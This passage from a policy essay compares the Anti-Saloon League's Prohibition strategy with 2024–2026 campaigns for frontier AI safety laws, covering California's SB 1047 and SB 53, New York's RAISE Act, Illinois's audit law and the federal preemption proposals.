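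Records of legal sales after repeal are consistent with this. According to American Heritage, the average American of drinking age consumed 2.60 gallons of pure alcohol a year in 1906–1910, 0.97 in 1934 and 1.54 in 1936–1941. The Depression probably explains part of the drop. Jacks and colleagues point out that consumption of cigarettes, which were legal throughout, fell by about 15 percent per person between 1929 and 1933.

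Some doubt that Prohibition reduced drinking much. Miron (1999), in *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, concluded that it had a modest effect on drinking and might even have increased it.

Dills and Miron (2003), in *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis*, estimate that national Prohibition reduced deaths from cirrhosis, a liver disease that heavy drinking often causes, by 10 to 20 percent, and that the state bans had very little effect. They show that comparing the average death rate during Prohibition (7.3 per 100,000 people a year) with the average for the other years from 1900 to 1997 (11.5) is misleading, because the rate had already fallen almost to its 1920 level by 1919.

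Law and Marks (2020) assess the state laws more favorably in *Did Early Twentieth‐Century Alcohol Prohibition Affect Mortality?*. After accounting for when enforcement began and which counties were already dry, they found that prohibition laws between 1900 and 1920 significantly reduced death rates. They also counted deaths from other diseases and from poor decisions, which may explain some of the difference.

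Repeal appears to have reduced accidental deaths but increased infant mortality. When cities allowed legal liquor again, deaths from accidents other than car crashes fell by 11.6 percent, or about 3,277 urban deaths a year, according to Jacks and colleagues. They attribute the fall mainly to fewer poisonings. Bootleggers had been redistilling industrial alcohol, to which the government required manufacturers to add poisonous methanol. In separate work, Jacks and colleagues associate repeal with a 4.0 percent rise in infant mortality in counties that went wet and a 4.7 percent rise in neighboring dry ones, which implies 26,960 additional infant deaths in total. They judge that repeal was probably bad for public health overall in the short run.

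The long-term benefit to people born under dry laws seems to have been small. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *The longevity of dry laws* (2025) describes a study that found these people lived about two months (0.17 years) longer in old age. These estimates don't count the killings by bootleggers and federal agents, which did much to turn people against the law.

### Votes and consent

The old saloon did not return after repeal. Almost every state barred brewers and distillers from owning or controlling bars, and fifteen prohibited all sales of liquor for drinking on the premises, according to Kyvig. Many repeal voters evidently still shared the League's original complaint about saloons, but they objected to a federal ban that covered a glass of beer at home and was enforced by armed agents.

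The League was good at changing how legislators voted, and it needed their cooperation only during votes. Enforcement required jurors to convict, police to refuse bribes and customers to avoid bootleggers, year after year, and the League could not threaten to vote any of them out of office. Dry laws lasted longer where residents were willing to do those things. In 1935, two years after repeal, 991 counties still banned liquor sales.

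## State laws on frontier AI in California, New York and Illinois

A law on frontier AI has to reach only a few large companies, which have lawyers, offices and reputations to protect, whereas Prohibition had to reach every barroom and many home kitchens. Between 2024 and 2026, legislatures in California, New York and Illinois passed four bills aimed at such companies, and governors signed three of them. The campaigners behind these bills relied on a small paid staff, expert knowledge and a wide circle of allies, but did not have the League's bloc of voters.

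### California's first bill and the veto

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. One of its co-sponsors was Encode, a nonprofit that Sneha Revanur founded in 2020, when she was 15. California lets outside organizations co-sponsor a bill and sit in on negotiations over its details, as Revanur explained in a May 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit.

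The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* applied to models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and more than $100 million to train. The bill required that, before training a model, a developer be able to shut it down completely and have a written safety and security protocol. The summary in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* also lists annual audits, reports of safety incidents within 72 hours and a new regulatory board.

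The maximum penalties would have depended on how much the developer spent on computing power to train the model. According to the law firm Pillsbury (2024), a first violation could have cost up to 10 percent of that amount, and a later one up to 30 percent. For a model that took $100 million of computing power to train, the maximums would have been $10 million and $30 million.

The Assembly passed the bill on August 28, 2024. FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* records 48 of the 80 members voting in favor. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. Overriding a veto in California takes two thirds of each house, or 54 votes in the Assembly, so the bill's backers needed the governor's support. The League's usual threat of defeat at the next election would have been of little use against him, because he was in his last permitted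 term.

### A smaller bill a year later

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts, including the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and the legal scholar Tino Cuéllar, how California should regulate frontier models. In their June 2025 report, they recommended transparency requirements and whistleblower protections. Wiener tried to put these recommendations into law with his next bill, SB 53.

Encode, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 53. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's official analysis, *SB 53* (2025), lists labor, civil society and AI safety groups among the supporters, along with Anthropic. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, and the state's Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations opposed it unless Wiener amended it. OpenAI had dropped its formal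 opposition, but Revanur says it was still lobbying against the bill.

SB 53 imposes its full duties on "large frontier developers", companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a document explaining how they decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what they do to prevent one and how they protect the model from theft. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escapes human control.

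The company must also publish a report with each new frontier model. It has 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident, and 24 hours to alert the authorities if lives are in imminent danger. The law protects employees who work on these risks from retaliation for reporting them.

The committee described this as "a very light-touch approach". A company has to explain whether and how it manages catastrophic risks, but the law sets no standard for its methods.

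The committee listed 13 ways in which legislators had narrowed the bill to answer its opponents. They removed whistleblower protection for contractors and a requirement for independent audits, which would not have begun until 2030. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. Some kinds of incident now count only if someone is harmed.

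The Senate gave the bill final approval by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after vetoing its predecessor, and it took effect in January 2026. The maximum penalty is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company large enough to be subject to all of the law's duties.

### New York signs one law and substitutes another

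Assemblymember Alex Bores, who later ran for Congress, and State Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The original bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Early drafts would have required outside audits and protected whistleblowers.

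Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on December 19, 2025, but only after legislative leaders had agreed to rewrite it. She objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments she signed in March 2026 replaced the original provisions with a text that closely follows California's. They removed audits and whistleblower protections, lowered the fines, and set the revenue threshold at $500 million, as in California.

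New York did keep some stricter terms. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and the maximum penalty rises from $1 million for a first violation to $3 million for later ones. The law creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to administer it, at the developers' expense. Large developers must register with that office, and privately held ones must name anyone who owns 5 percent or more of the company. Failing to register costs $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which a company of this size could easily pay. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

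The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* acknowledges in its findings that the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily. The legislature's stated reason for a law is that not all of them provide information that is "consistent and sufficient".

### Illinois adds an auditor

Illinois legislators considered several approaches. Representative Daniel Didech proposed the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, which combined rules for frontier developers with child protection rules for chatbots. Senator Bill Cunningham's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) took nearly the opposite approach. It would have freed a developer from liability for critical harms it had not caused intentionally or recklessly, provided it published a safety protocol and a transparency report.

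The bill that passed was SB 315. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Organisational requirement in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*, the Senate replaced the whole text of a bill from the previous year and passed it on May 21, 2026, and the General Assembly completed its passage eight days later. The Daily Herald reported that the bill had broad support from both parties and the backing of both OpenAI and Anthropic. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6. Even Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) described it favorably, noting that it was modeled on the California and New York laws.

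Many of the definitions in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* match California's almost word for word. The Illinois act's main addition is an annual audit, starting in January 2028. A large developer must hire an outside auditor in which it has no financial interest, may not make the fee depend on the result, and must show the auditor the unredacted versions of what it has published. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

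The auditor judges whether the company has done what the act requires, not whether a model is safe. A company therefore has reason to promise little in its safety framework, since a weaker framework makes the audit easier to pass and breaking the framework can bring a fine. Still, an auditor who can see the internal documents might discover that a company has ignored its published plan, which an outsider reading its website could not.

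| | SB 1047, California | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York | SB 315, Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Vetoed September 2024 | In force January 2026 | In force January 2027 | In force January 2027, with the framework and audits from 2028 |
| Who has the full duties | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
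| Outside audits | Annual | None | None | Annual |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of computing cost, then 30% | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

### What one state can do

The League had to win one place after another because a dry law applied only within its county or state. By contrast, when a developer publishes its safety framework on a website, people in Texas can read it as easily as people in California.

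This gives one large state nearly national reach. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three states have "effectively established a de facto national compliance standard", since developers will operate the same models in those states and everywhere else. By contrast, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), written by lawyers at another firm, describes the act as adding to a patchwork of state laws. In practice, a company can follow the strictest rule on each point by reporting every incident within 72 hours and hiring the auditor that Illinois requires. A fourth state's law would change little unless it required something the first three did not.

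AI campaigners therefore don't need to win dozens of states to affect the whole industry. But each dry state brought the League more reliable votes in Congress, whereas California's SB 53 gives a congressman from another state no new reason to support a federal law. Congress could also override all three state laws, as some opponents of the laws have urged.

Campaigners in California and Illinois cannot begin with friendly towns, as the League did. One of the 13 concessions in California stops cities and counties from regulating frontier models, and the Illinois act reserves the subject to the state. Most towns would have had little to regulate, but San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, might have been an exception.

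Later laws have copied earlier ones, as the League's did. Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Revanur thinks California made New York and Illinois easier to win, because legislators elsewhere had seen a governor take on the industry's lobbyists and get credit for it. Illinois's law supports her view, since the state went from having no such law to requiring audits, starting two years before California's abandoned audit requirement would have.

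In New York, Bores and Gounardes had written a stronger bill than California's law, which gave Hochul a ready-made, milder text to replace theirs. The first state law can evidently weaken a more demanding bill elsewhere, as well as encourage a state without a law to pass one.

None of these laws limits how capable a model may be, and none requires permission before a release. A company that publishes its framework, follows it and files its reports can train any model it likes. The nearest equivalent for liquor would have been a law that made each brewery publish its rules for running saloons but let the saloons stay open.

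The laws' supporters often present this as an advantage. A statement on Encode's press page recommends transparency, whistleblower protection and incident reporting because they improve safety "without meaningfully increasing restriction". At the signing in Illinois, Didech said governments had responded to cars, electricity and air travel with safeguards rather than bans.

Revanur defends the laws differently. She admits that many companies were already publishing safety plans, but thinks the main gain is that capable states now have officials working on the subject, who could act quickly if AI became more dangerous and the federal government did nothing. New York fits this argument best, because its new office can write rules. But the only rules the law mentions are additional reporting and publication requirements, so the legislature would probably have to act again before the office could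 stop a company from releasing a model.

### How Encode works

Encode began as a network of unpaid high school and college students. They could get many people to call a member of Congress, but Revanur found that the calls seldom produced the result she wanted. She was also uncomfortable claiming to speak for the public, whose opinions on AI she thought were varied and often half-formed.

She now looks for groups that already have a stake in the subject and lets them speak for themselves. These include child-safety organizations, parents whose children died after becoming attached to AI companions, actors and singers who fear that software will clone their voices, and conservatives worried about family life. For SB 1047, Encode's staff recruited labor unions and Hollywood actors and coordinated letters of support.

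The League got more from its churches, which supplied money and the names of dry voters. A bereaved mother can move a legislator who would ignore a policy expert, but he can't learn from her testimony how many votes he might lose. In May 2026, Revanur herself did not expect many people to choose a candidate based on AI in that year's elections.

Encode makes up for some of this with expertise. Its staff follow a bill from the first draft to the hiring of the officials who will enforce it. The League handled that last stage badly after 1919. Revanur's best example is internal deployment, a company's own use of a model it has not released, which matters because the most capable models are often ones the public cannot use. She says that industry lobbyists wanted the subject out of SB 53 and that advocates who understood it kept it in. The law requires companies to send the state summaries of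 their risk assessments for internal deployment, but the legislature dropped a requirement to make the assessments public.

She also chooses demands differently from the League, which sought to close saloons when no brewer had volunteered to do so. Encode looks for something that a few AI companies already do voluntarily and asks the state to require it of all of them. A company cannot easily call such a rule impossible when a competitor is following it, but the law starts out requiring roughly what the industry already does.

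Revanur's case for persistence is that SB 1047 made SB 53 possible even though the earlier bill failed. The first campaign built the coalition, got legislators used to the idea and attracted Newsom's attention, and his expert group supplied the outline of the second bill. She accepts that SB 53 passed partly because it was much weaker, and partly because new models had meanwhile made officials in Sacramento more anxious. She also allows that SB 1047 may have done some harm because its supporters asked for too much too soon.

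*Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism*, by the research group AI Impacts, argues that fighting for flawed proposals and losing is quite harmful. Its examples are an American energy tax proposed in 1993 and the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which gave opponents something unpopular to rally against. SB 1047 probably still helped on balance, mainly because the governor had to offer an alternative after vetoing a bill that both houses had passed. The alternative he commissioned led to a law.

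Encode treats its opponents far more gently than the League did. In 2025, during the final negotiations over SB 53, OpenAI subpoenaed Encode in connection with Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's restructuring. Encode had filed a brief in the case. A sheriff's deputy delivered the papers to Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, at home during dinner. OpenAI called it routine litigation. Revanur publicly criticized the company but, in the same statement, called its concerns about collusion reasonable. She expected to meet its lobbyists in every state capital and wanted to be able to work with them.

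OpenAI opposed the audits in California but supported them in Illinois less than a year later. Revanur does not take credit for the change. She thinks that OpenAI's own employees had begun to object to its politics, and that its leaders could see the tougher approach was failing.

When Governor Herrick weakened a League bill in 1904, the League set out to end his career. Newsom vetoed one of Encode's bills and Hochul narrowed another to about the scope of California's law, yet Revanur counts both states' laws as victories. Encode may have had little choice, since it could not have carried out a threat against either governor. Its willingness to compromise has produced laws quickly, but governors considering whether to weaken its next bill have not seen it punish anyone for doing so.

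### Can a mass movement change its demands?

One answer would be to build a popular movement that politicians do fear. Anton Leicht argued against this in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* in 2025. People join a movement because of a broad idea and a specific demand, he wrote, and they tend to feel betrayed when the demand changes. Useful AI policy has to keep changing because the technology does. If activists had organized around a halt at the level of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, their demand would have been practically unworkable two years later.

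Leicht thinks the lack of a visible measure of success makes this worse. Road safety campaigners can move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because anyone can see whether fewer people are dying. Nobody can observe a fall in the risk from advanced AI in the same way, so supporters might keep pressing for an outdated rule or drift toward more popular causes such as jobs and the environment. He prefers narrow organizations that represent a particular group, and names Encode as a good example.

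The League's history partly supports him. The League would not compromise on beer in the 1920s, but before 1919 its followers had accepted one new demand after another, because each plainly meant less liquor. Superintendents also set the demands without consulting the members, which helped. AI campaigners could copy that arrangement, but they would have a harder time convincing people that an audit rule and a limit on computing power serve the same cause.

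Leicht also fears that an organized movement would discredit the support that already exists. In his view, a politician cares about 5,000 activists as a sign of the wider public mood, not for their own votes. If wealthy funders turn out to have assembled them, they are much weaker evidence of that mood.

That would not matter if the 5,000 were ready to switch parties, as the League's voters were, because their votes would count no matter who had organized them. Leicht's account better fits people who are worried about AI but would still vote for their usual party, which seems to have been true of most worried people in 2026.

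Leicht's more recent objection, in *The Flood* (July 2026), concerns the alliance that safety groups had formed with unions, child-safety groups and populists to protect state AI laws from Congress. He described the alliance as good at blocking things, but argued that most of its members would never give up state laws in return for rules on frontier models, even if the safety groups came to think the bargain worthwhile.

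Revanur concedes that people with different aims unite more easily against a common enemy than behind a common proposal. She handles this by deciding in advance what Encode will not support. When a partner asks for help with a child-safety bill, for instance, Calvin checks whether it would restrict free speech. Revanur also relies on trust built over repeated fights, which makes allies more willing to listen when they dislike a clause.

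The state laws suggest that a broad coalition runs into the trouble Leicht describes only when one ally's gain is another's loss, as it would be in a trade of state laws for federal ones. Unions, for example, could support SB 53 without giving anything up. Keeping a bill narrow can put off conflicts between allies. The act that passed in Illinois left out the child protection rules in Didech's earlier bill, and its Senate champion, Mary Edly-Allen, said she would like to deal with child safety later.

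AI Impacts advises campaigners to build a wide popular base by seeking allies in both parties and among people culturally unlike themselves, but to avoid taking positions on anything except their original issue. More people will agree with a group about one subject than about several. The League took a similar approach. The alliance around AI is at least as varied as the League's, but its members have not agreed on a single question to ask politicians.

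Leicht takes seriously the case for one large coalition with a common strategy. On this view, Democrats will lead any regulation of technology, and no Democrat can build a majority against unions, child-safety groups and public opinion. Safety campaigners would therefore have to accept those allies' priorities or achieve nothing. But Leicht thinks several independent groups, each able to talk to a different kind of politician, would do better.

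Revanur's experience is the best practical argument for a popular base. She describes making a sensible case, building relationships with everyone who mattered and still getting "clobbered by industry". Encode's experts saved the provision on internal deployment but not the audits or the $10 million penalty. Legislators might have made fewer concessions if they had expected to lose votes over them.

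## The fight over a federal AI law, 2025–2026

Congress could override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois with a single act. Republican leaders, the White House and much of the AI industry have wanted some version of that act since 2025, but Congress had not passed one by December 2026. AI companies mostly want federal law to displace state rules, whereas the League used the Webb–Kenyon Act to protect dry states' bans and then sought a constitutional amendment to extend the ban to wet states.

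The table lists the four main proposals to override state AI laws.

| Proposal | State laws it would override | For how long | New federal duties for AI developers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget bill, May–July 2025 | Most laws regulating AI | Ten years | None | Senate removed the freeze, 99–1 |
| Defense bill, November–December 2025 | No agreed text | No agreed text | No agreed text | Republican leaders dropped the idea |
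| Great American AI Act, draft of June 2026 | Laws on developing AI models | Three years | Safety frameworks and audits | Sponsors rewrote it |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk | No expiry date | Frameworks, audits, licensed assessors and emergency orders | In committee |

### The ten-year freeze

House Republicans put the first freeze into the budget bill that the House passed in May 2025. Such a bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, so they could hope to pass the freeze without Democratic votes. But Senate rules require each provision of the bill to affect the federal budget, so Senator Ted Cruz of Texas rewrote the freeze as a condition on broadband grants to states.

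Supporters of the freeze argued that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies and help China. State officials of both parties objected. Moore (2025), a Massachusetts state senator, and his colleagues wrote to the state's members of Congress, predicting that after ten years the industry would resist any regulation of its "entrenched systems". A petition against the freeze gathered more than 60,000 signatures, according to Common Sense Media's *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate*. The group also commissioned a poll in which more than four in five voters agreed that AI brings risks and that the country "shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade", although the wording made agreement likely.

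The freeze failed because Republican senators could not agree on it. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state protects musicians from software that imitates their voices, negotiated a five-year version with Cruz, then abandoned the deal and moved to strike the freeze. The Senate removed it on July 1, 2025, by 99 votes to 1.

The margin overstates the opposition. Even Cruz voted to remove the freeze after the compromise collapsed. Senators who wanted a narrower override lost nothing by joining him, so the vote was a poor guide to how the Senate would treat a better bill.

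### The defense bill and the executive order

In November 2025, House Republican leaders considered attaching an override of state AI laws to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Alvarez (2025), in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, dates the first reports to November 17. President Trump publicly backed the idea the next day.

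The leaders gave up within weeks. Some Republicans wanted to let states keep laws against fraud and harm to children, while Trump objected to safety laws such as New York's RAISE Act, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. The defense bill also needed Democratic votes in the Senate, but the override offered Democrats no federal safeguards in return.

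Trump then signed an executive order on December 11, 2025. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. It also directed White House officials to recommend a federal law overriding state laws that conflicted with the administration's policy (Mitchell, 2026, *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*).

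The order could not cancel a state law. The Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law, but a president's instructions to his own officials don't count as federal law for that purpose. Congress can expressly override state rules, as all the proposals in the table were meant to do. Courts can also set aside a state law that conflicts with a federal statute, and an agency can override state law by regulation if Congress has given it the power. Without a federal statute on frontier AI, government lawyers have little basis for arguing that the state laws conflict with federal law.

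Companies can still argue that a state law violates the Constitution itself, for example by burdening trade between states. The trade argument became harder to win in 2023, when the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law against selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the pork came from farms in other states. Similarly, California's frontier AI law affects companies mainly because they do business in a large state. A company might do better to argue that forced disclosure violates its freedom of speech.

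The court fight has centered on Colorado, which Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* describes as the test case. Colorado's 2024 law dealt with discrimination by AI systems that help make decisions such as who gets a job or a loan. A ruling on it might therefore settle little about laws on catastrophic risk.

The order did little to intimidate state politicians. Its opponents included the Republican governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Spencer Cox of Utah, according to *Massachusetts Legislators Announce Opposition to AI Regulation Moratorium Order* (Office of Sen. Mike Moore, 2025). Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump signed the order. Levy (2026) found in *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI* that lawmakers of both parties were still passing AI laws the following June. Some legislators may have quietly dropped bills for fear of a lawsuit,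 but that would be hard to detect.

### An override in exchange for audits

The politics changed in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional ability to carry out cyberattacks. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes how Trump administration officials began to take AI's national security risks seriously after months of dismissing them. Even some supporters of an override now thought that one giving nothing in return was out of date.

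On June 4 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. Two more members of each party joined them. The draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but left states free to regulate how people use them.

In return, developers with annual revenue above $500 million would have had to publish safety frameworks and undergo audits. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million a day. A 30-day violation could have cost $30 million, ten times the largest penalty allowed under any of the three state laws.

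Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" those three laws and let state attorneys general enforce the new federal standards. The draft would also have ended California's requirement that developers summarize their training data, with no federal equivalent for smaller companies, and part of the state's requirement on watermarks in AI-generated media. The office defended ending the training-data requirement as a way to spare startups and open-source developers (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026).

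American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* presents the case that the bargain would reduce fragmentation by setting one national baseline, while leaving states most of their authority over consumer uses. The main objection came from Brad Carson, a former congressman who now leads Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that campaigns for AI rules. He said state laws had been a floor that other states could build on, and the bill would make them a federal ceiling.

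Carson's objection is strong because the technology and the laws were both changing quickly. Illinois legislators had approved mandatory audits only six days before the draft appeared, and three years is a long time to forbid other states from doing the same. Bullock called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety but thought its broad override made it harmful on balance.

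Like safety groups, industry and labor groups objected to the bill, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that House Democrats' own commission on AI came out against it within hours. Trahan said she was open to changes but wanted Congress to act that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bipartisan AI Framework Open to Changes, Key House Democrat Says* (2026).

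### The campaign against Trahan's draft

Trahan was an obvious target because Obernolte needed a Democratic partner to call the bill bipartisan, and legislators in her state had protested against both the 2025 freeze and the executive order. In December 2025, they had asked her and other members of Congress for help.

The campaign began before anyone outside the negotiations had seen a final text. In May ARI, Encode, Public Citizen and other groups launched a petition asking Trahan not to sponsor an override. MacKenzie's *Voters Warn Trahan* reported that it already had 3,800 signatures from Massachusetts voters. More than forty organizations then sent her a letter. On June 1 ARI announced advertisements telling her constituents to call her office, and by then the petition had passed 4,000 signatures, according to MacKenzie's *ARI Launches Massachusetts Ad Campaign Urging Rep. Trahan to Oppose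 Preemption*.

The signatures came from across the state, which has nine House districts. If they were spread evenly, about 450 came from Trahan's district, though the campaign probably found more because it was looking for signers there. The League could do better in many districts because it had a standing list of dry voters and a record of mobilizing them against candidates.

On the same day, The Tech Oversight Project's *Trahan's Constituents Oppose Congresswoman's Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026) reported a poll of 637 likely voters in the district. Sixty-three percent opposed weakening existing laws on catastrophic AI risk, and 58 percent said they would be less likely to support a candidate who favored it. But the polling ended two weeks before Trahan published the draft, so respondents were judging a campaign group's description of it. Many of those who said "less likely" would also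 still vote for her.

Some of the campaign's warnings look exaggerated compared with the draft. A local activist said the state would no longer be able to protect residents from deepfakes, and a Tech Oversight Project (2026) letter listed a Massachusetts law against fake sexual images among those at risk. But that law punishes people who misuse an image, and the draft exempted laws on the use of AI. Opponents could reply that courts might read "development" broadly, and that they had to campaign before they knew what the bill would exempt.

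Pressure continued after the draft appeared. A group of 203 state legislators, 98 of them Republicans, asked Congress on June 16 to remove the override. Massachusetts advocacy groups wrote to Trahan the next day. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) described her as caught between a bipartisan compromise and a party moving away from it.

Trahan's seat is safely Democratic, so a few thousand constituents switching to a Republican would not have unseated her. A primary challenger or trouble with her own party was a more realistic worry. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and its allies applied similar pressure to the three co-chairs of the Democratic commission. ARI's *Coalition Petition Urges Democratic AI Commission to Oppose Preemption* reports more than 25,000 petitions, over 3,000 of them from the co-chairs' districts, an average of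 roughly a thousand per district.

She stayed in the negotiations, although The Tech Oversight Project had asked her to leave. Seven weeks after releasing the draft, however, she and Obernolte introduced a bill with a much narrower override. The announcement, reproduced by Capitol Releases, credits feedback from interested groups. That feedback included the petition, as well as comments from the state legislators, the House Democrats and experts who offered specific corrections. Targeting one lawmaker probably helped change the bill's terms, but it did not stop the bill.

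### What the July bill would do

The new bill, the FRONTIER Act, would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Developers above certain revenue and spending thresholds would have to publish a safety framework, follow it, report serious incidents and hire an independent auditor every year.

The under secretary would also license assessors to judge whether the largest developers had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines that level as one where a model's expected benefits outweigh the risk. Illinois's auditor, by contrast, checks only whether a company has done what the law requires.

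The bill would also let the secretary of commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk, a power that none of the three state laws gives an official. A provisional order could last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

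In exchange, states could no longer impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting about catastrophic risk. They could still pass laws on child safety, consumer protection, privacy and their own purchases of AI. It is unclear how a court would read "new". A state might argue that the duties it already imposed on developers were not new, but the bill also forbids states to "enforce" covered laws, and its sponsors want a single national standard.

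Under the narrower override, a state could regulate many more things than under the June draft. But the override has no expiry date, so the state would not automatically regain the power to regulate the rest after three years.

The changes won over Public Knowledge, a technology policy group that had opposed the draft. In comments published by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, called the new version the strongest AI safety proposal to date. Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, considered it better than the draft but still objected to the override of state laws and the lack of any route for whistleblowers. California's whistleblower protection might survive, since it does not obviously fall within the three areas where states would lose authority.

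LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill, H.R. 9925, was introduced on July 23 and referred to two House committees, with no later action. By September, IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* described the chance of any AI safety law passing before the November elections as remote.

### Federal bans and pauses

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) itself accepts that federal law might override some state rules. Its paper *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* proposes a narrow override on certain conditions. ARI also wants the government to check developers itself at first, because there is not yet a reliable market in private auditors, and to keep the authority to act if private auditors later fail.

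Senator Sanders and Representative Casar proposed a much stricter law, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, on September 23, 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until a new cabinet department had rules and a way to review models. After that, developers would need federal approval before releasing an advanced system.

What the bill would ban depends on how it defines superintelligence. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) describes it as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability. But the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor might argue that some existing models already qualify.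 The summary also covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

The department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which presumably means forced dissolution. The United States would also seek agreements to prevent superintelligence abroad. This addresses part of the objection about China, though a treaty would take longer to put in place than a pause on American companies.

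Several AI company employees endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI. Cappelletti still thought it was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress that had failed to pass weaker rules. The bill also lacks the kind of support that dry states gave the League, since none of the three state frontier laws comes close to a ban.

Sanders and Representative Ocasio-Cortez had already proposed a national halt to new AI data centers in March 2026. Their bill, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*, would keep the halt in place until Congress passed comprehensive AI legislation that "expressly terminates the moratorium". Even a law with strong safeguards would therefore leave the halt in place unless it included that clause.

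### When a patchwork helps each side

Brewers and distillers benefited when neighboring states had different liquor laws, because they could ship from a wet state to customers in a dry one. But one state's strict AI law tends to shape what developers do in every state.

A patchwork of state laws helps AI campaigners as long as any large state is willing to go further than Congress. It also gives them something to trade for federal rules. Developers would have had much less reason to accept federal audits in 2026 if California, New York and Illinois had passed no AI laws.

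The patchwork of state laws is less useful to advocates of restricting AI when they want stronger measures. California could require reports from a company that sells there, but it would struggle to stop that company from training a dangerous model in Texas. If it tried, it might also lose jobs and tax revenue to Texas without making anyone safer. A pause on advanced AI needs a federal law for much the same reason that a dry state needed Webb–Kenyon.

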